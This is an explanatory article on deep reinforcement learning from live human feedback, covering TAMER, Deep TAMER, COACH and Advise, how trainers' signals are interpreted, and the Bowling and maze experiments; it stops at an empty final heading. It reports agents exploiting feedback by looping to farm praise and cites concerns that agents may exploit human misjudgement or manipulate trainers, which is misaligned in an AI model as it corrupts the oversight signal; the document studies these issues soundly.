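# Deep reinforcement learning from interactive human feedback

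## Training an agent with live human feedback: the basic ideas

Deep reinforcement learning from interactive human feedback is a way of teaching a computer program a task by having a person respond to its attempts. The program, or agent, makes its decisions with a neural network. The person, or trainer, can approve or disapprove of what the agent does, compare its attempts, give advice, or take over the controls. Any such signal counts as interactive human feedback if it changes the agent before training ends. The feedback can replace the numerical score that a programmer would otherwise have to write, or supplement a score that comes too rarely to learn from.

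In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues ran such sessions with nine trainers on the Atari game Bowling. Each trainer first played two games, to provide a human score for comparison, and then practised giving feedback for ten minutes. The experimenters then reset the agent, and the trainer taught it from scratch for 15 minutes, watching it play and signalling "good" or "bad" roughly a thousand times. The game ran at about 20 frames a second, and at each frame the agent could move the bowler up or down, release the ball, make a rolling ball curve, or do nothing. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes of training, and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did.

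The trainer's job takes little explaining. For an earlier experiment with Tetris, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had instructions read aloud to people from outside computer science: press "p" for a move you like and "n" for one you dislike, press more than once for emphasis, stay silent if you prefer, and do not judge a piece until it has landed. They added a tip for an agent that never does what you want, which was to punish more often and then reward the right move heavily when it finally appears. (The best trainer won a choice of vodka or dinner.)

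### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of decisions. At each time step the agent is in a state, which is the information about its situation that is relevant to choosing an action. In the Bowling sessions, the state was the two latest game screens. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the task reward, such as points scored. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can involve chance, such as turning left 20% of the time and right 80%. Later rewards count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

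Two further quantities matter a great deal for reading human feedback, and Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, set out both. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Averaging the action values in a state, each weighted by how often the policy picks that action, gives the state value V(s). The advantage is the difference:

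A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose an agent stands at a fork, with γ = 0.9. Turning right yields 4 points at once and ends the game. Turning left yields nothing now and 10 points at the next step, then ends it too. The action value of right is 4, and that of left is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. For a beginner that turns left 20% of the time, the state value of the fork is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. For a better agent that turns left 90% of the time, it is 8.5.

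| Action | Action value | Advantage for the beginner | Advantage for the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | +4 | +0.5 |
| Right | 4 | −1 | −4.5 |

The action values are the same for both agents because the fork hasn't changed, but the advantage of turning left shrinks as the agent makes it a habit. People's praise may follow either pattern. One trainer says "good" after every left turn, while another is delighted the first time and indifferent by the fiftieth. An algorithm designed for the first kind of trainer can misinterpret feedback from the second.

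### Why use a trainer at all

People usually tell an agent what its task is with a reward function, a formula that assigns a reward to what happens at each step. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in a busy city. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) makes a similar point about driving, where the agent has to stay on the road, avoid obstacles and go fast all at once, and adds that the right behaviour sometimes depends on the person the agent serves.

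A reward formula that looks right can also go wrong. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that left a game early to avoid losing points. A trainer who sees this happening can object immediately. This seems to help, but only partly, because the researchers also report concerns that an agent may learn to exploit mistakes in human judgement, or to manipulate the trainer into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy.

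In other tasks the reward is easy to state but sparse, meaning that it arrives too rarely. The standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that an agent exploring by trial and error has almost nothing to learn from. Bowling, another Atari game, has a milder form of the problem. According to Warnell and colleagues, several deep reinforcement learning systems of 2016 trained for days and still scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270, probably because of the sparse reward. A trainer can give feedback on a promising approach before the score changes.

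Deep reinforcement learning also takes a lot of experience. The methods of 2015 needed tens of millions of video frames to learn good strategies for Atari games. At the speed of the Bowling sessions, a 15-minute session holds about 18,000 frames, and ten million would take nearly six days of continuous play. In a simulator, which can run faster than any person could watch, the extra experience mostly adds computing time. On a physical robot it causes wear and breakages, and Knox and Stone remark in their 2009 paper that a car should not learn to drive by crashing into road barriers. A trainer usually understands the task before the session starts, and researchers hope this knowledge can replace much of the trial and error.

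### What a neural network adds, and what it costs

The 2008 Tetris agent predicted the trainer's approval without a deep network, using a weighted sum of features, numbers that its designers had chosen to describe the board. Such a model has few weights, so it can learn from few examples, but somebody has to find the right features first. Raw images are much harder to work with, because a single pixel's brightness is almost useless for judging whether a ball is heading for the pins. The useful information is in how thousands of pixels fit together, and a deep network can learn such combinations from the images themselves, layer by layer. To test whether this made a difference, Warnell and colleagues had nine trainers teach the older linear version of the method. It failed to learn a useful policy from the same Bowling screens in the same 15 minutes.

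The drawback of a deep network is that it has many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The network in the Bowling study takes in two grayscale screens of 160 × 160 pixels, or 51,200 input values. Its encoder, which reduces the screens to 100 numbers, alone has 76,035 parameters. A trainer who gives a thousand signals provides about one for every 76 of these parameters. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning makes up for this shortage of data with more play, but a person with only fifteen minutes can't give many more signals. Much of the design work in this field therefore goes into making good use of limited human signals, for example by training the encoder beforehand on images from random play, without a trainer present.

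### The forms a signal can take

A button press for "good" or "bad" is only the simplest possibility.

| Form | What the trainer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Judges recent behaviour by itself | Pressing "good" or "bad"; rating from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Judges one stretch of behaviour against another | Choosing the better of two short clips |
| Advice | Says what to do in a given situation | "If the lane ahead is blocked, turn left" |
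| Correction | Supplies a better version of what the agent did | Pushing a robot's arm into the right position |
| Takeover | Blocks an action or takes the controls | Stopping a catastrophic move |

Scores and comparisons are evaluative feedback, which indicates how good the agent's behaviour was but not what it should do instead. Advice and correction carry more information per signal but require more from the trainer. As Knox and Stone observed in 2008, a person can often tell that the agent did badly without being able to say why, in which case disapproval is easy to give but advice is hard. Takeover overlaps with evaluation. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) treats a blocked action as strong negative feedback from a trainer who never gives praise.

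*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and covers other forms of feedback too, including descriptions ("wooden surfaces need a special cleaner") and signals that people send without meaning to, such as a grimace. To compare how well different forms teach, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and descriptions, in ten environments. For each form, they used the feedback to train a network to predict reward, then trained an agent on the predictions. Some forms matched an expert agent in three of the environments, but all fell well short in others. Descriptions did best overall. However, the feedback came from simulated trainers, programs that computed it from the true task reward or from expert agents, and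 each set held 10,000 examples. The experiment therefore compares how much a learner can extract from each form under good conditions, but it didn't test how well tired or distracted people would supply that feedback.

### Live feedback, demonstrations and batches of labels

A person who can do the task might instead show the agent how. Knox and Stone concede that demonstrations can give the agent a competent policy before it takes a single action. But some tasks are too hard for the available people to perform, and some machines have too many joints for anyone to control. An agent that copies recorded actions can also make a small mistake, land in a situation the demonstrator never met, and go further astray from there. Copying also tends to limit the agent to the demonstrator's level. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues compares a person giving feedback to a sports coach, who cannot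 match the athlete but still gives useful criticism. Similarly, the six Bowling trainers whose agents outplayed them gave useful feedback on play they could not match.

Live feedback overlaps with labels collected in batches. In the batch approach, which developers of language models use widely, people judge recorded behaviour when the system prompts them. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods that don't need the person to be present continuously, which they consider key to practicality. Labellers can work at their own pace while the agent keeps practising. Warnell and colleagues stress a drawback. The best-known comparison method of 2017, by Christiano and colleagues, needed on the order of 10 million simulator steps while people were giving their judgements, and a robot in a real room has no simulator running in the background. Since those judgements changed the agent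 during training, they also count as interactive feedback. The Bowling trainer differs in that she watches the agent in real time and chooses when to react.

That freedom makes silence ambiguous. A trainer who says nothing may be content, undecided or distracted, whereas a labeller who skips a question has clearly given no answer. Knox and Stone's 2009 algorithm avoids misreading silence by learning nothing from it. Silence is also common, since trainers give a lot of feedback at first and very little later, according to earlier studies cited in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020).

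### Where the idea came from

Animal trainers have long shaped behaviour by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it, and some early software used the same method to teach tricks to simulated and robotic dogs. Cobot, a more ambitious attempt, was a chat program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, where it could propose a topic, introduce two users or start a word game. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave users the commands "reward" and "punish", and counted a hug or a spank as a weaker signal. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions.

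Cobot learned the preferences of the users who had clear ones, even though its average reward fell over those months. Isbell and colleagues explain that the reward fell because people grew bored with actions they had once liked, and because satisfied users stopped responding. This was an early warning against treating human approval as an ordinary task reward, where such a decline would mean that the agent was failing.

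In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) let people reward a simulated robot. People used the reward button to encourage what the robot should do next as well as to judge what it had just done. When the researchers added a way to give such guidance, the robot learned significantly better in a second study.

Both systems fed human reward into standard reinforcement learning. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, instead learns to predict the trainer's approval and picks the action with the highest prediction. In Tetris it cleared an average of 65.89 lines by its third game, when the four other learning programs in Knox and Stone's comparison were clearing between 0 and 5. TAMER's advantage was how quickly it learned. Three of the other programs eventually cleared far more lines, with one reaching 586,103 after 3,000 games, while the fourth peaked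 at 50. The 2009 paper extended TAMER to faster tasks, in which several actions happen before a person can react.

Deep TAMER introduced deep networks in 2017. COACH, a method from the same year that treats feedback as an advantage, had a deep version by 2019. Most of these studies used fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by recruiting 50 people with no knowledge of the algorithms or tasks. They also replaced the buttons with a window over which the trainer hovers a mouse, giving the agent a graded score at every step. Ten minutes of this feedback raised success rates by up to 30% over the same kind of learner without a trainer. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on that system and converts the scores into comparisons between moments close together in time, because a trainer's standards drift over a session. Researchers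 have also continued to develop methods that learn from human takeovers, and *Q-OIL* (2026) is among the latest.

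## What a trainer's signal means: reward, value, advantage or label

When a trainer presses "good", the agent receives a number, usually +1, and the agent's designers have to decide beforehand how to interpret it. The number could be something the agent has earned (a reward), or it could mean that the action is good (value), better than what the agent usually does (advantage), or correct (a label). Researchers have built algorithms on each of these interpretations.

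In the table, f is the feedback for taking action a in state s. The definitions of reward, advantage and label come from *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021). The definition of value comes from the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

| Reading | Definition | What the agent does with a "+1" | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
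| Reward | f = R(s, a), the reward for this one step | Adds 1 to a total and looks for ways to collect more over time | Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values from rewards |
| Value | f = Q(s, a) under the policy the trainer has in mind | Moves its prediction for the action towards 1, and picks the action if no other prediction is higher | TAMER |
| Advantage | f = Q(s, a) − V(s) under the agent's current policy | Makes the action more likely than it is now | COACH |
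| Label | f = 1 if the trainer's intended policy would choose a, otherwise 0 | Counts one more vote that the action is right | Advise, SABL |

In the fork from the previous section, turning right scores 4 points at once and turning left scores 10 a step later. For left and right respectively, a trainer would give 0 and 4 if she reported one-step reward, 9 and 4 if she reported values, +4 and −1 if she reported advantages to the beginner, and 1 and 0 if she reported labels. TAMER would learn to turn left from all of these signals except one-step reward. Shah and colleagues point out this weakness in TAMER, which relies on the trainer to have already taken the future into account.

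An agent that treats feedback as value can also become less likely to repeat an action after being praised for it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they taught the robot to stay still in front of a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. One reward was less than the robot had learned to predict for staying, so the reward lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. An agent that treats feedback as advantage doesn't have this problem, because any positive signal strengthens the action.

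### Labels as evidence about the right action

Advise, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013 under the name "policy shaping", treats each signal as a vote from a trainer who sometimes makes mistakes. Let C be the probability that a vote is correct, and Δ the number of "right" votes minus the number of "wrong" votes for an action in a given state. Zhang and colleagues give the probability that the action is a good one as

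P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If the trainer is right 80% of the time, one vote for an action puts the probability that it is right at 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. For a trainer who is right 60% of the time, two votes give only 0.69, and for one who is right half the time, votes carry no information. A second "+1" therefore makes the agent surer that the action is right without implying that the action is any better. To choose an action, the agent multiplies this probability by the probability that its own learning from task reward gives the action, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1 across actions. If that learning favours neither of two actions, and one has two votes from the 80% trainer while the other has none, the agent picks the first 65% of the time.

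SABL, by Loftin and colleagues, also treats signals as evidence about the policy the trainer wants. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, it adds parameters, learnable from the session, for how often the trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. This lets the agent learn from silence. For example, a trainer who never errs but praises only 20% of right actions and punishes 90% of wrong ones is silent after 80% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones. If right and wrong were equally likely beforehand, her silence makes it 89% likely that the action was right.

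Surveys disagree about how to classify Advise. Zhang and colleagues list it among methods that treat feedback as reward, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes it as using feedback to guide the policy itself. The second description seems more accurate, because Advise's formula never adds up votes over future steps. Bahrpeyma also finds that none of the well-known methods for human evaluative feedback does reward shaping, which means adding an extra signal to the task reward to speed up learning. TAMER and Deep TAMER replace the task reward with predicted approval, while COACH, like Advise, uses feedback to guide the policy.

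### Why adding up praise can go wrong

Treating feedback as reward looks like the natural choice, since reinforcement learning already has good methods for maximising reward. The main argument against it comes from Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, who had first described the problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

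1. Trainers give more praise than criticism.
2. In most tasks the agent can return to a state it has visited before, and so can repeat a stretch of behaviour forever. If most feedback is praise, at least one of these loops probably earns more praise than criticism.
3. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the praise stops with it.
4. So an agent that cares about distant rewards nearly as much as immediate ones will prefer a profitable loop to the goal.

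There is good evidence for the first premise. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 69.8% of signals were positive, and 16 of the 18 trainers gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of the session, when agents usually perform worst. Knox and Stone checked 46 trainers from their earlier work on Tetris and on mountain car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Praise outweighed criticism for 45 of them and equaled it for the other. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

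A small example shows how the rest follows. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step back, which seems sensible. An agent one step from the goal can finish, which is worth 1. Or it can step back and forth forever, collecting −0.5, +1, −0.5, +1 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth

(−0.5 + 0.99 × 1) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25

An agent that maximises the sum will therefore pace up and down in front of the goal. A myopic agent, which has a discount factor of 0, compares +1 with −0.5 and enters the goal. In this example, looping gives the higher return once the discount factor exceeds about 0.82. To prevent looping at 0.99, the trainer would have to make the punishment for a step back almost as large as the praise for a step forward (about −0.97), or press the button about 25 times when the agent arrives, and few people would think of doing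 either.

Knox and Stone tested the argument in two ways. They first had agents maximise the feedback predicted by 19 models, learned from the mountain car trainers, under different discount factors. With no discounting, all 19 agents got the worst possible task score, and 18 did with a discount factor of 0.99. All 19 collected more predicted praise per episode with no discounting than as myopic agents, so they failed at the task even though they succeeded at the objective the designers had given them. However, these trainers had taught myopic agents and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one.

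To address this, Knox and Stone ran a second test with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They randomly assigned each person to train an agent with one of five discount factors. The agent had to cross a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Among the 42 trainers whose data they kept, success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Agents with a discount factor of 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents with no discounting (p = 0.0006). The feedback of 35 trainers contained at least one profitable loop.

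Some trainers adapted by punishing more. Most of those whose agents had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward, and one in the 0.9 group complained that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the trainers who mostly punished still left a loop of actions that the agent could repeat for a net gain in reward.

The third premise matters a great deal. Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with 107 trainers, but let the agent treat the task as continuing, so that reaching the goal sent it back to the start, where it could receive more praise. This removed the penalty for finishing. Agents with a discount factor of 0.99 now had the highest rate of full success, although the differences from agents with factors of 0, 0.7 and 0.9 were not significant.

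The far-sighted agents had also learned something about where the goal was. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route after training, 9 of the 19 successful agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, while none of those with a discount factor of 0 or 0.7 did. A myopic agent learns little beyond which steps the trainer liked, so the trainer has to micromanage it.

This argument against summing praise applies only to tasks that end at a goal, so summing might still work in other tasks. The maze was an easy case, since the agent knew how every action would move it and could update its estimates for all 30 cells about 40 times per step. When Knox and Stone used a planning method that concentrates on nearby cells, as agents must in larger tasks, the agent did significantly worse even in the continuing version. It assigned high values to the places where it had already received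 praise and tended to stay near them.

### Judging an action against the agent's record

The value and label readings both assume a trainer judges an action the same way however the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with another group from Mechanical Turk, who trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The instructions said the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, with an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and +50, which had points marked for praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock.

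The dog followed a script and did not learn. Everyone watched three episodes. In the first two, one group saw a bad dog, another an alright dog and the third a good dog. In the last, all three groups saw the alright dog, so its first step was the same action in the same place for everyone, and only the dog's earlier performance differed.

| Dog in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
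|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog is improving | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright, so the dog is steady | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good, so the dog is getting worse | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. The improving group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from one another. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points, so the result is an average tendency that many trainers may not share.

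Tiredness could explain why feedback dwindles over a session, but it can't easily explain why one group praised the same step that another group punished.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles an advantage. For example, an agent might make a single choice between three actions with values 10, 6 and 0. If it picks them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the value of its state is 1.6. For a better agent with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the state's value is 9.6.

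| Action | Value | Advantage for the poor agent | Advantage for the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | +8.4 | +0.4 |
| Middle | 6 | +4.4 | −3.6 |
| Worst | 0 | −1.6 | −9.6 |

The middle action deserves praise from the poor agent's trainer and criticism from the better agent's, although its value is 6 in both cases.

In the earlier version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues connect this pattern with strategies that professional animal trainers learn. One is diminishing returns, or praising a good action less as the learner adopts it. This saves the trainer effort and removes the need to separate training from use. In the table, the advantage of the best action falls from +8.4 to +0.4. Another strategy is differential feedback, or matching the strength of the signal to the size of the improvement or decline, which draws attention to the decisions that matter most. The poor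 agent would receive stronger praise for the best action than for the middle one.

Policy shaping, as a training strategy, means praising an imperfect action while it is still progress and punishing it once the learner can do better. The sign of the middle action changes in just this way. The strategy gives the learner a direction to move in even when it is nowhere near the right behaviour. (It has nothing to do with the algorithm of the same name, and Advise cannot make use of it. If a trainer first praises an action and later punishes it, the votes simply cancel out.)

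### Does the advantage reading fit?

The dog study supports the advantage interpretation less strongly than its summary suggests. If a dog always takes the same route, each step has an advantage of zero, because the value of the state equals the value of the only action the dog takes there. Under the advantage interpretation, trainers in the steady group should therefore have left the slider in the middle, but they gave the lowest average score of the three groups. Trainers in the getting-worse group should have been the harshest, but they were, if anything, slightly milder than the steady group. A plausible explanation is that participants, who were told to get the dog there fast, compared its route with the shortest one as well as with its own record, which would make their signal a mixture of advantage and label.

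The amount of praise is also a problem for interpreting feedback as advantage. In any state, the advantages of the actions average out to zero when each is weighted by how often the agent takes it. For the poor agent above, 0.1 × 8.4 + 0.1 × 4.4 − 0.8 × 1.6 = 0. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage in size would therefore give about as much criticism as praise over a session, but 45 of the 46 trainers whom Knox and Stone checked gave more praise. Trainers may be comparing the agent with how it behaved a few minutes earlier, which a learning agent will often improve on. But this doesn't explain why they praised Tetris agents that barely cleared a line.

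An algorithm may not need feedback that matches the advantage exactly. MacGlashan and colleagues show that, in theory, COACH's updates still point in the right direction on average if the trainer adds the same amount to her feedback for every action in a given state. The differences between actions must still be right, and a trainer with only two buttons can't express those. She would press "good" for both the best and the middle action of the poor agent, even though one has nearly twice the advantage of the other. The agent would then give up the worst action first. Once it was choosing evenly between the other two, their advantages would be +2 and −2, and she could tell them apart with the same two buttons. So the sign may be enough if the trainer keeps changing her judgement as the agent improves. If she stops paying attention after the first phase, the agent can settle on an action that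 is acceptable but not the best.

### What a wrong reading costs

MacGlashan and colleagues tested how much the match between trainer and algorithm matters by using simulated trainers instead of a person. The agent had to reach a corner of an 8 by 5 grid while avoiding a row of bad cells. One simulated trainer passed on the task reward. Another judged actions by a fixed standard, giving +1 for each action that matched the best policy and a larger positive signal at the goal. A third reported the exact advantage under the agent's current policy. They ran each combination of trainer and algorithm 99 times.

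| Algorithm | Task reward | Fixed judgement of each action | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learns well | Fails by looping to avoid the end | Mostly flounders; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes |
| TAMER | Can fail | Does best | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improve |
| COACH | Poor in its simplest form; reasonable if feedback also reaches earlier actions | Does well | Does best |

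Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH was the least affected by other kinds of feedback, but a simulated trainer who reports exact advantages is probably an easier test for it than real people would be, judging by how they scored the dog.

Shah and colleagues were more favourable to Q-learning. They argue that it should converge with labels, because an agent that is right at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² and so on, and any wrong action removes a term. Q-learning also learned from labels in their 10 by 10 grid. But their argument depends on the agent continuing to receive 1s indefinitely. If the episode ends at the goal, the agent can collect more by alternating right and wrong moves forever. This is the loop problem again, and it is probably why Q-learning failed with the fixed judge.

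The original version of COACH ignores the discount factor, so it can end up with a poor policy when the feedback is a reward or a label. A modified version, E-COACH, provably converges under reward, label and advantage feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum. The proof assumes that the trainer gives the same kind of feedback throughout.

Trainers differ in how they use reward, punishment and silence. Zhang and colleagues report a 2016 study by Loftin and colleagues in which some trainers rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, others mainly punished mistakes, and some hardly responded at all. Silence therefore suggests a mistake when it comes from the first kind of trainer, but a correct action when it comes from the second. Experience of training pets and the way the agent responded both affected which strategy people used. Instructions also affect what silence means. Cederborg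 and colleagues (2015) told trainers that the agent would interpret their silence as positive, or as negative, and found that the agent had to interpret it that way to perform well.

Researchers have not settled on how to interpret a trainer's signal. One-step reward has the least support as a description of what people do. Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence from 2019 that trainers don't typically give it, and that people use reward and punishment to communicate. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, considered it an open question whether people prefer value or advantage. Bahrpeyma favours advantage, but relies on the dog study and adds no new data on trainers. Zhang and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by having the agent work out during the session what kind of feedback its trainer gives, and adapt to it.

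## Deep TAMER: learning to predict the trainer's approval

A TAMER agent doesn't need to plan, because it relies on the trainer to take an action's consequences into account. It only predicts how she would respond to each available action and takes the action with the best predicted response. This makes training a supervised learning problem, in which a program fits a model to examples with known answers. Deep TAMER keeps this method but uses a deep network as the model, so the agent can learn from raw images.

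### The linear version

The feedback model in Knox and Stone's 2009 paper is a weighted sum of features:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

H is the trainer's hidden rule for giving feedback, and Ĥ is the agent's estimate of it. The weights of Ĥ start at zero. At each time step, the agent checks whether the trainer has pressed a button since the previous step. If so, it subtracts its prediction from her signal and changes each weight in proportion to this error and to the value of that weight's feature. The agent then computes Ĥ for every action in the new state and takes the one with the highest prediction.

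Suppose a Tetris agent has just two features, the number of holes a placement leaves and the number of lines it clears, and a step size of 0.1. It drops a piece that leaves two holes and clears no lines, and the trainer presses "bad" (−1). The agent had predicted 0, so the error is −1, and the weight for holes changes by 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. The agent now predicts −0.2 for a placement that leaves one hole and −0.4 for one that leaves two, even on boards it has not encountered. Because the same weights apply to every board, feedback from a few dozen button presses can guide the agent across an enormous number of positions.

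With small steps and few signals, the predictions may never match the trainer's signals in size. Knox and Stone point out that the agent will still choose correctly as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in the same order as H.

The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted approval and never tries anything at random. Knox and Stone found that this worked in both of their tasks, because the trainer's criticism makes the agent explore. If she keeps punishing an unwanted action, its predicted approval eventually falls below that of another action, and the agent tries that one instead. The method needs some other form of exploration when there are good actions that the trainer doesn't know about.

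TAMER is also easy to build from existing software. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, list the changes that convert a standard learner:

- set the discount factor to 0;
- always take the action with the highest prediction;
- put the trainer's signal where the task reward was;
- skip the update if there is no signal;
- remove the mechanism that passes reward back to earlier actions;
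- consider a step size of 0.01 or less.

In mountain car, where the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, they added a rule that spread each signal over several recent actions. Nineteen people trained agents this way. For the first five episodes, these agents reached the goal faster on average than a standard learner that used the same features and that Knox and Stone had tuned for performance over 20 episodes. After that, the two performed about equally. However, the state in mountain car has only two numbers, compared with 51,200 in Bowling.

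### What Deep TAMER does at each step

Deep TAMER's feedback model has two parts. An encoder turns the latest two screens into 100 numbers, and a smaller network, the head, turns these into one prediction for each of the four actions. For a single action a in state s and a signal h, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

ℓ = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

The weight w reflects how likely it is that the trainer was responding to that particular action, and is zero except for actions in roughly the four seconds before the signal. Warnell and colleagues run the following loop about 20 times a second:

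1. The agent observes the screens, computes a prediction for each action and takes the action with the highest one.
2. It records the screens, the action and the time.
3. If the trainer has just given a signal, the agent pairs it with every recent action that has a nonzero weight. It stores these pairs and immediately adjusts the network to reduce the loss on them.
4. At every tenth step, whether or not the trainer has done anything, the agent draws some old signals at random from the store, along with their actions, and adjusts the network on those.

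The immediate update lets the trainer's latest signal affect the agent's behaviour at once. The second kind of update uses what Warnell and colleagues call a feedback replay buffer, a store of past signals that the agent learns from repeatedly. Their trainers gave about one signal every 25 steps, so 100 steps typically brought four updates from new signals and ten from the buffer. Each button press also yields about 75 training pairs, one for each game step in a four-second window, although neighbouring screens are nearly identical.

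A possible drawback of the buffer is that it keeps and replays every signal from the session, so praise from the second minute still affects predictions in the fourteenth. This is harmless if the trainer judges by a fixed standard. But if she praises an action while it is still progress and punishes it later, as participants in the virtual dog study tended to, the old praise partly cancels the new criticism and the agent adapts more slowly. Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards, and wanted a learning method that could follow such changes.

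### Two ways to use one signal

TAMER and Deep TAMER also differ in how they measure error when one signal could refer to several actions. TAMER takes a weighted sum of its predictions for the whole window and compares that sum with the signal. Deep TAMER compares the signal with each prediction separately. If Σ denotes a sum over the steps in the window, and cₜ and wₜ are the weights, the losses are:

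| Method | Loss for one signal |
|---|---|
| TAMER | (h − Σ cₜ Ĥ(sₜ, aₜ))² |
| Deep TAMER | Σ wₜ (h − Ĥ(sₜ, aₜ))² |

Suppose a window contains two steps, each with a weight of ½, and the model predicts 2 for one and 0 for the other. If the trainer gives +1, TAMER's weighted sum of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 matches the signal, so its predictions stay the same. Deep TAMER has a loss of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and its update moves both predictions towards 1. TAMER can attribute all the praise to one action, while Deep TAMER treats each action as if it had earned the signal by itself.

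Treating each pair separately assigns some feedback to the wrong actions, but many of these mistakes should average out over a session. If the network could fit every situation separately, the loss would be lowest when each prediction equalled the weighted average of all the signals that had followed that action. Moving the bowler up before a bad throw receives the same −1 as the throw itself. If the same move also comes before good throws, its average falls in the middle, while the bad throw's average stays low. Averaging cannot distinguish two actions that always occur together. Separate treatment also makes each pair a complete training example that the agent can store and replay.

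### Learning to see before the trainer arrives

A thousand button presses are too few to train the encoder's 76,035 parameters. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained it in advance, as one half of an autoencoder. This is a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses an image into a short code and the decoder, built as its mirror image, tries to reconstruct the image from the code. Nobody has to label anything, because the original image is the right answer. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average squared difference between the originals and the reconstructions:

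(1/M) × Σ ‖sᵢ − g(f(sᵢ))‖²

Here f is the encoder, g is the decoder, and s₁ to s_M are the training images, which came from an agent that played at random in a simulator. A code of 100 numbers can't hold a copy of 51,200 pixel values, so to reconstruct the screen, the encoder has to preserve what changes from one image to the next, such as the positions of the bowler and the ball. Once it could do this, Warnell and colleagues froze the encoder, so that the trainer's feedback changed only the head.

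The head has two layers of 16 units and four outputs. Including the usual constant term for each unit, it has 1,956 parameters, or about two per signal in a typical session.

Pre-training of this kind can fail in two ways. The reconstruction error counts every pixel equally, so an encoder can lose a small object, like a ball, with little increase in error. Random play may also never reach the screens that a skilled player sees. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) uses the same method, with an autoencoder trained on frames from random exploration and a small reward network on top. It also introduces a new architecture for reconstructing game frames from short codes. Because simple games use few colours, this architecture sorts each pixel into one of a few classes of object. So a standard autoencoder may not be good enough for every game.

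Deep TAMER doesn't need a simulator while the trainer is present, but this preparation used one. A robot without a simulator would first have to collect images by moving at random, which might be slow or unsafe.

### The Bowling experiment

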